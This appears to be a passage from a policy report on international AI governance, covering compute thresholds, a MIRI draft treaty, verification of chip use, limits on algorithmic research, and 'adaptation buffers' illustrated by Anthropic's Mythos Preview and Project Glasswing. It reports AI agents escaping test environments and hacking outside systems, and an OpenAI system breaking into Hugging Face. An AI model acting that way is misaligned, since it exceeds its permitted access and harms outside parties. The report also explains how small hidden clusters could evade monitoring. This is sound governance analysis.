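States must also be willing to let inspectors in. By the 1990s the major powers had little military use for chemical weapons and needed to get rid of large, ageing stockpiles. Few governments think of frontier AI that way, so this condition would be harder to meet for AI than anything in the table.

An AI inspectorate would need a way to revise its rules quickly, which the OPCW has mostly managed without. The set of dangerous chemicals changes slowly, so the OPCW's list still covered most of them after 22 years without an amendment, whereas a FLOP threshold could be badly out of date after two years. The 2018 vote on Syria suggests that an agency should make such decisions by majority, since a single opponent could otherwise keep an obsolete limit in force.

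Central inspection is easier when there are few suppliers, but it can work with many, since the OPCW copes with thousands of plants. It can also work when private groups are able to make the weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the sarin that it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and OPCW investigators concluded that Islamic State had fired mustard gas at the Syrian town of Mari' in 2015. The OPCW works against such groups mainly through governments, helping them to write laws and train customs officers, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons*. Good defences also help, partly because they make a weapon less worth having.

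Four precedents are very weak evidence for any list of conditions. If the answers in the table were coin tosses, at least one of the six rows would match the pattern of inspectorates about a third of the time. Anyone judging the answers also already knows how each case turned out. The three rows that match all follow from having to process a material in bulk, so they amount to little more than one finding.

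The politics of the two cases also differed. Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 horrified many governments, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical stockpiles. The chemical treaty was ready for signature by January 1993. Negotiators on biological weapons did not have a full draft until 2001, when a new American administration had little enthusiasm for arms-control treaties. If they had finished ten years earlier, biology might have a weak inspectorate today, and countable quantities would look much less important.

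## Compute limits and inspections when the required training run keeps shrinking

Inspectors can ignore small groups of chips only while nobody can train a dangerous model on them, and each year better training methods reduce the amount of computing that is safe to ignore.

### The dilemma of a fixed threshold

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a training run, get permission for it or not carry it out. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, recommend using a threshold to select models for closer examination. They also want every threshold to have a procedure for updating it.

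The procedure is necessary because developers can train increasingly capable models without exceeding a fixed compute limit. Suppose an agency bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP to keep a certain ability from spreading. If the compute needed for that ability falls tenfold each year, a developer can reach it a year later with 10²⁴ FLOP, without breaking the ban. The agency could lower the limit tenfold every year, but it would then have to supervise more and more developers, starting with a few large companies and expanding to start-ups, universities and eventually hobbyists.

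Low thresholds also catch a lot of harmless work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for misuse, such as mass-producing fake images and cloned voices, with that needed for ordinary projects, such as spam filtering and speech transcription. Every ordinary project in the comparison needed more compute than the misuse did. With the compute for one biomedical experiment, someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. Any FLOP limit low enough to block that kind of misuse would also block the experiment.

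The dilemma applies only to an agency that has promised to stop a specific capability from spreading. An agency that supervises the most advanced models at any given time can keep its compute threshold where it is or even raise it.

The US and the EU both allowed for changes to their compute thresholds. The revoked US order let the commerce secretary update its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and lets the European Commission change it without a full vote of Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) approves of this faster process but notes that it doesn't settle how experts would choose the new number. The experts would also have to allow for improvements made after the main training run. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that current techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute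 would. A regulator could set the threshold 30 times lower to allow for this, but at a catch-up rate of 10, that margin would last only a year and a half.

### A draft agreement with numbers

In November 2025 four researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is a complete treaty text that sets low compute limits and includes measures meant to keep them effective as training needs less compute. Under the treaty, states would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds people at every mental task, and the halt could last decades.

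| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without any report |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

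An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so an owner of faster chips would reach the limit with fewer of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, used about three times as much, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low partly as a buffer against better algorithms, but that buffer has already shrunk. If the catch-up rate has been 10, a run at the limit now achieves roughly what 10²⁵ FLOP achieved when they published the draft.

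A technical body would administer the agreement under an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. The body would test models trained in the monitored range to learn what a given amount of compute could now produce, which would give it some evidence for choosing a new threshold. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director could immediately change the FLOP limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research.

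Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either country could veto it. Scher and colleagues wanted to make the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure. But the veto would also make them hard to tighten, and a fixed limit on FLOP becomes looser as the required training run shrinks. A better rule would require consensus to raise a threshold but let the director's cuts stand unless both countries objected.

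### How long the limits would last

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision long used for training, and a well-run cluster might use half of that capacity. In a year, which has 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring would perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

At that speed, reaching the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP would take four years. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast. Either way, a secret run at the limit would be slow, so the two rules work well together when the agreement starts.

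Now take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is 400 times the cluster's yearly output. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, it comes within one year's work after

*t* = ln(400) / ln(*r*) years.

The same method shows when the capability would fall below each of the draft's thresholds.

| Catch-up rate *r* | Years until it needs less than 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year | Years until it needs less than 10²² FLOP |
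|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, if research limits work | 11.4 | 14.8 | 22.7 |
| 3, pretraining only | 4.2 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| 6, capability index | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 10, Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 20, MIRI's overall estimate | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The draft is meant to hold for decades, but at any of the measured rates an unmonitored cluster could train a model with the capability within six years. To prevent this, the agency would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters as fast as the compute requirement fell. If the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, the limit would drop from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. At a factor of 10, it would take 14 months. Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

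### Where the calculation could be wrong

The biggest uncertainty is whether one rate can describe both huge runs and small ones. Some improvements help large runs most, so the compute requirement may fall quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches what 16 chips can do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months, versus every eight months in a standard estimate. Most of the gain at that scale came from the switch to the transformer. The cluster's yearly output is 250,000 times larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the slowdown there should be milder. Ho and colleagues, whose work gives the rate of 6, did not have enough data to test whether progress depends on scale.

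Several other things would lengthen the wait. If a secret project spent nine-tenths of the cluster's time on experiments, the wait would be 7.5 years at a rate of 3 and 2.8 years at 20. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their best methods and data secret, which could substantially slow everyone else's progress. A ban on large runs would also leave small developers without new, stronger models whose answers they could train on.

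The faster, less precise arithmetic would shorten that time by about eight months at a rate of 3, and a hidden cluster of 160 chips would shorten it by two years. Progress could also come in a jump, as it did with the transformer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

The starting figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is an example, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a catastrophically dangerous model. The calculation also applies only to capabilities that no published model has yet. An agreement could not remove capabilities from circulation once a published model has them, and the draft contains no provisions for doing so.

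### Why the agreement restricts research

Limits on compute would not by themselves stop people from finding better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute each took to develop. Barnett is also one of the draft's four authors. About half of the improvements could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer, which is half the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculation.

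These figures cover only published experiments that worked and leave out methods that companies kept secret. The compute used to develop a new method was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s, and a limit of 16 H100s would start to slow research considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also expect compute limits to slow progress, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lasting limit might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs. This would be the worst outcome for an inspectorate, because progress would speed up in the runs that inspectors don't check.

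So the draft restricts research as well. States would have to prevent research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on how to train it outside monitored sites. They would also have to stop advances in AI chip manufacturing and designs for more efficient chips, which use less power and are easier to hide. Officials would decide which restricted topics researchers may pursue under supervision and which nobody may pursue, fund, teach or publish.

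The rate of 1.5 in the table is a possible result of such limits, not an estimate of their effect. Imperfect limits would still be useful, since even a rate of 2 would give almost nine years before the cluster could train the capability. But a failure could not be reversed, because a better algorithm is permanent once people know it, unlike a missing chip, which a state can bring back under control. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments would need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

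### Checking on researchers, and what it costs

Inspectors cannot measure ideas, so they would have to monitor people. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations doing similar work. States would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Inspectors would also approve medium-sized training runs only if the runs used methods on an official list, so a developer who proposed an unfamiliar method would reveal that someone had done forbidden research.

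Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. An agency could plausibly keep in touch with that many people. But tens of millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. In the 1960s, a small team built a working centrifuge cascade. Interviews would also reveal much less if AI systems did the research themselves, and Barnett wrote in 2026 that companies were racing to achieve this.

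The historical precedents are mixed. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In the 1990s an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, a gentler way to keep experts from dangerous projects. Scher and colleagues also cite the old American export rules on cryptography, but these did not stop strong encryption from spreading. They caution that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that it works.

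They call restricting research "normally a bad idea", and these restrictions would have serious drawbacks. People who had broken no law would have to report to foreign officials about their work, and universities would have to stop teaching parts of computer science. A government could use the same powers to watch or silence its critics. The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Exempt research would be hard to separate from banned research, because a better way to train a diagnostic model may also work for a general one. The permitted work would also use more electricity because of the ban on efficient chips.

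Scher and colleagues reply that letting a handful of people build superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously. This justifies the restrictions only to someone who already thinks the danger is extreme and close. The restrictions would be far out of proportion for an agency with a more modest aim, such as delaying the spread of hacking tools by a year.

### Checking what chips are doing

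To verify the training limits, inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners declared and that nobody has hidden chips elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent verification methods, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. It covers only operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, and most of the methods would be less effective if a dangerous run needed only a few chips.

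| Layer | How it works | If a dangerous run needs only a few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they have run | Could still work if every chip had them |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Every small site would need one |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work | A small run could disappear in measurement error |
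| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Fewer people would know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Fewer people to question |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Much less activity to detect |

States could start on the last three almost immediately. The first three need new technology, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until substantial research has been done. Building security into new chips would also mean replacing the older, less secure ones.

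*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is more hopeful about starting soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. They could also restrict the connections leading out of a group of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but not enough to take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres.

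At a known site, inspectors could add up the declared work and check that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This is the AI counterpart of nuclear material accountancy, and it too has trouble detecting small diversions at large plants. A data centre with 10,000 H100s at 50% use performs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 63% of that annual capacity, which even careless accounting should reveal. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 0.63%, or a little over two days. Each time better algorithms require the agency to lower its threshold tenfold, its measurements must become ten times as accurate.

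Power meters could help show when a site is training a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a statistical test for the regular rhythm of a training run in a data centre's electricity use. The test raises an alarm when the signal is stronger than in 99% of simulated cases without a large run. Inspectors who applied it once a day to one site would get three or four false alarms a year, and they would first need reliable data on the site's normal operation. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measures would work well against a state trying to disguise its training.

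Hidden chips are even harder to find when there are few of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s from its size, heat and power supply. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which is less than many electric-car chargers. Under the draft, states have 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but registration of the smallest ones is expected to continue into the second year, according to its appendix. Training spread over many sites would weaken site inspection further, because no single site would need to look suspicious.

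### What limits on training miss

A threshold on training compute counts only the compute used to create a model. Developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and a program can recognise the right answer, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The extra attempts don't change the model's training FLOP, so the model stays on the same side of the threshold.

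This gap matters more as running models gets cheaper. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a rule based on the amount of inference would erode as a training threshold would, because next year's model will need less computing to do the same dangerous task.

Further training of an existing model is a smaller gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 1% is 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit on modifying existing models. But Scher and colleagues give 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, and 1% of that is 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is below that limit and which inspectors could approve.

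The draft does not restrict ordinary inference. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research, so letting people run them was fairly safe. If a more dangerous model existed, states would have to monitor inference too. Barnett explains that this would be much harder than monitoring training, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. He adds that inference on a dangerous scale might need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

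### Chip production as a remaining chokepoint

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, but they do not make chips easier to manufacture. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to Barnett, new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. An agency could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a declared site long after its FLOP threshold had become useless.

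The draft would do this, and would also let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. States that did not join would normally be unable to buy these chips, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Controlling production is also easier to start than searching for chips already sold.

Untracked chips are the main problem with relying on supply controls. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16. Old chips eventually fail or become too costly to run, so the untracked stock would shrink if no new chips were added to it. But if chips last about five years, the catch-up rate would have to be about 3 or less for the stock to disappear before a cluster of 16 became dangerous. At a rate of 10, a cluster that size would become dangerous in half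 that time. China is also building its own supply chain, which an agency could not monitor without Beijing's agreement.

Concentrated chip production would help less once a dangerous training run could be done on the graphics cards in gaming computers. A few factories might still make all the cards, but the cards would go to millions of homes. Barnett wants governments to keep the more powerful chips where inspectors can reach them, by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging those buyers to rent computing from large data centres. Universities and small companies would then depend on a few cloud providers for their research, and those providers, or a government with authority over them, could cut off access.

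## The time between a capability's first appearance and its spread

An agency that cannot stop a capability from spreading may still learn of it early enough to help people prepare. On this view, the agency should oversee the few developers at the frontier and expect everyone else to catch up eventually. Its success depends on how much defenders can do before that happens.

### The argument in steps

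Pilz and colleagues supply most of the argument, which has five steps.

1. The developers that spend the most on training are usually the first to reach a new capability, including a dangerous one.
2. These developers are few, and their data centres are large enough for an agency to find.
3. If they test their models and report the results, the agency learns of the capability while hardly anyone else has it.
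4. Other developers need months or years to reproduce it.
5. Defenders can use that time to make the capability less harmful.

An agency that works this way never has to search for small clusters of chips. Falling costs also improve the leaders' models, so the same few companies should reach the next dangerous capability first, and the agency can repeat the process.

The third step can fail because a developer can't report an ability it hasn't noticed. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview for security work, and the model's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. A developer that tested only for the abilities it had tried to create would have missed them. Companies also have a reason to avoid thorough testing, since a bad result can delay a product. An agency would therefore need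 the power to require tests, and probably to run some itself.

### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, developed a similar idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she thinks trying to keep dangerous models scarce indefinitely would fail and would damage freedom.

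Toner distinguishes frontier targets, which stay expensive, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, which quickly get cheaper. Terrorism is a problem of fixed capabilities. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Their work would become more invasive and less effective.

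She proposes that governments instead treat the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the capability is widely available. Governments can lengthen it by starting it sooner with better tests and forecasts, possibly before any model has the capability, or by delaying its end with limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

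For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery from major attacks. For biology, her examples include DNA screening, disease monitoring, vaccines that work against many germs, and stockpiles of protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field.

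Toner is closer to many supporters of nonproliferation than her title suggests. She has found that, when pressed, they often want only to delay open releases by a year or two, which she would accept. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. It therefore doesn't address the main concern of the MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty to halt progress for decades. They mainly fear losing control of AI itself, and Toner is much less confident that societies could adapt to that loss of control.

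She warns that a buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. There would be no buffer if someone discovered a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking, because attackers would already have those models.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

The release of Mythos Preview in 2026 came close to testing this idea. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the programme's first partners, and about 50 organisations initially had access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and 99% of them were still unfixed at launch.

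The partners quickly found serious flaws, more than 10,000 of them by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, were far slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75.

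That count was taken well before the usual 90-day deadline and probably missed repairs that maintainers had not announced. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies repairing their own code did better, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a Claude model that was already on sale to the public. There were too few people to check and repair code, and a better model for finding flaws made that shortage worse.

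In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

### When the interval ended

The first comparable open model arrived sooner than Anthropic had forecast. On 14 August Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights were public by early September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement. A single open model is enough to end the buffer, although one early arrival does not refute Anthropic's forecast, which concerned many companies.

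The delay before a capability spreads depends on which skill one measures. Fasano and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building working attacks, but it was weaker at complete attacks with many stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could finish 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once, the best result for any open model it had tested but still behind the leading models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on simulated networks, followed in November. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at multi-stage attacks as Mythos Preview was, the delay for that skill was seven months at most.

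Few people could have predicted from public tests when the capability would spread. British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were due for release. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three weeks later, another Chinese company announced GLM-5.3. An agency should therefore plan for the earliest plausible arrival rather than extrapolate from the best open model it has tested.

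Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, doubts that the buffer mattered much. In early October he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible harm. A wave of critical flaw disclosures, which some people called "Black October", followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

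His evidence does not show what would have happened if attackers had had a similar model in April. By the time they got GLM-5.3, defenders had spent five months repairing software with a similar model, and similar models probably find many of the same flaws. September may have been calm because the danger was exaggerated or because the repairs worked. The calm had ended by late November, when Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

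### How long defences take

AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for cyber skills and describes it as time for defenders to prepare. Some defences can be put in place in that time, but others take many times as long.

| Defence | Typical time | Does it fit into 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a repair for one serious flaw | Two weeks on average for flaws that Mythos Preview found | Yes |
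| Repairing common software and giving users time to install the repair | Two to four and a half months | Usually, if the software updates itself |
| Replacing old industrial equipment | 10 to 20 years in the normal course of business | No |
| Changing a cryptographic standard | Nearly eight years to choose the first post-quantum standards, then years to install them | No |
| Producing a vaccine against a new virus | Almost 11 months for the first widely used Covid-19 vaccine | No |

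The second row follows from the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. If a repair comes sooner, researchers normally publish the flaw about 45 days later. A flaw repaired in two weeks therefore becomes public after about 59 days. One repaired just before the deadline can stay private for about 135 days, longer than the shortest estimate of the lag.

Users also have less time to install security patches now that AI can turn those patches into attacks. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports tests in which Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. The model also built 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows kernel patches without the source code. An agency should therefore count how many machines have been updated, because counting finished patches will overstate how ready defenders are.

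A water company can't replace its control equipment in five months, but it can disconnect that equipment from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep records that reveal an intruder. These measures don't require knowing which flaw an attacker will use, and they are most of what can be done to protect old machines during a short buffer.

Cryptography shows the value of an early forecast. NIST invited proposals for post-quantum encryption in 2016, long before anyone had a machine that could break the existing methods, and published its first standards in 2024, so replacements were ready to install when AI companies found weaknesses in current encryption in 2026. If NIST had waited for the first successful attack, a seven-month buffer would have been nearly useless.

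Vaccines are harder to prepare because nobody can finish one before knowing which virus it must stop. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first widely used vaccine that December, faster than for any previous vaccine. A government could use a buffer to prepare factories, plan clinical trials and stockpile masks. The estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from hacking tests, so the biological buffer could be longer or shorter. Attackers would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it, which may give defenders some extra time.

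### What an international body could add

Anthropic ran Project Glasswing without a treaty, and Britain and the United States have tested models together without one. An international body would be worth having only for tasks that companies and individual governments do badly.

One use of this time is to warn everybody. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model that Moonshot had released on 16 July and planned to publish with open weights by 27 July. An agency could make such tests routine, include Chinese testers, and tell every member what kind of attack to expect and roughly when. It should send the details of unrepaired flaws only to the companies that can repair them, because some governments would exploit those flaws.

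The agency would have to settle its procedures in advance. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. An agency that needed six months to agree on a warning would often issue it after the open model had been released.

Access is a second gap. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its expansion in June, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A company will naturally start with large firms and the software it uses itself. A hospital network in a poor country may run the same software but have nobody to install repairs. An agency could pay for access, translate instructions and send engineers. It could also negotiate guarantees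 of continued access. In 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and defenders abroad had no say in it.

A third possibility is an agreed delay before anyone publishes the weights of a model with a newly dangerous ability. A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and competitors who privately agree to hold back products could be accused of acting as a cartel. Governments could instead set one rule for every company. A three-month delay would extend a lag of 4 to 7 months to 7 to 10 months, enough for the full disclosure timetable and several months of installation.

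Zhipu's two-week pause suggests that such a rule has some chance of working. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). But two weeks is only the average time needed to write one repair. The extra work on safeguards also achieved little, since Fasano and colleagues still got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts.

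Falling costs limit how long a delay can last. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year and hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could train the same capability after about 11 months. A much longer delay would have to apply to many more companies. It would also keep cheap tools from defenders. The Next Web reports that when an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

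### Where the argument fails

Extra time helps little if a capability greatly favours attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers whose models are only slightly better could make up for this by running many more copies for defence. This might work in a computer network, though the models would need permission to enter sensitive systems and act without waiting for a person. It would do much less against a contagious virus, because more analysis can't replace clinical trials or vaccine factories. For such capabilities, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict their spread.

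There is also no buffer if the leading developer publishes its weights at once. The best open models have so far trailed closed ones, but they may not always. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by removing hacking data before it published the model. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so removing the data was apparently not enough.

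A developer that hides a dangerous capability shortens the buffer without outsiders noticing. If a company uses a dangerous model internally for three months before telling the agency, and an open model follows five months after the capability first appeared, defenders get two months instead of five. Whistleblowers and resident inspectors could help expose this at a private company. A secret government programme would be much harder to expose, and the government running it might want the weaknesses to stay unrepaired.

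A capability's first appearance gives no early warning if the first model to have it causes the harm by itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). No competitor had to copy those agents for the damage to occur. To prevent something worse, an agency would have to act while the developer was still training or testing the model. Defenders also could not safely rely on an uncontrollable model. Even if its developer kept it secure, falling costs would eventually let someone less careful train another.

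## The case that falling costs call for stronger and earlier central control

Supporters of strong central control start with cases where early warning is of little use because nobody can build a defence before a capability spreads. A capability that could kill millions of people is expensive when it first appears, so an agency has only a few developers to control. As the cost falls, more people acquire it, and eventually controlling them means watching nearly everyone. The spread of the capability is therefore a reason to act early, while control is least expensive and least intrusive.

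The cost of training an AI model to a given level of capability may fall a hundredfold in under two years. Governments spent about six years negotiating inspections for biological weapons and failed to reach an agreement. If states start designing an AI agency only after they see the danger, the agency will probably open too late.

### Easy nuclear weapons

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this problem through a counterfactual history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

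In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would want to hide how easily a nuclear bomb could be made, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stay quiet without telling them why. The government could close physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would eventually work it out. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, officials could confiscate glass and batteries, though they would never find them all. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, constant police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb.

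The world avoided this because the physics happened to be difficult. Kemp's history of the centrifuge suggests that the barrier has since weakened for states, but it still stops small groups.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world governs itself very differently. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He calls the present system the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but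 thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four ways in which a technology could have this effect.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Policing that stops them in advance, in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance |
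| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | Much worse global warming | Regulation that all states adopt |
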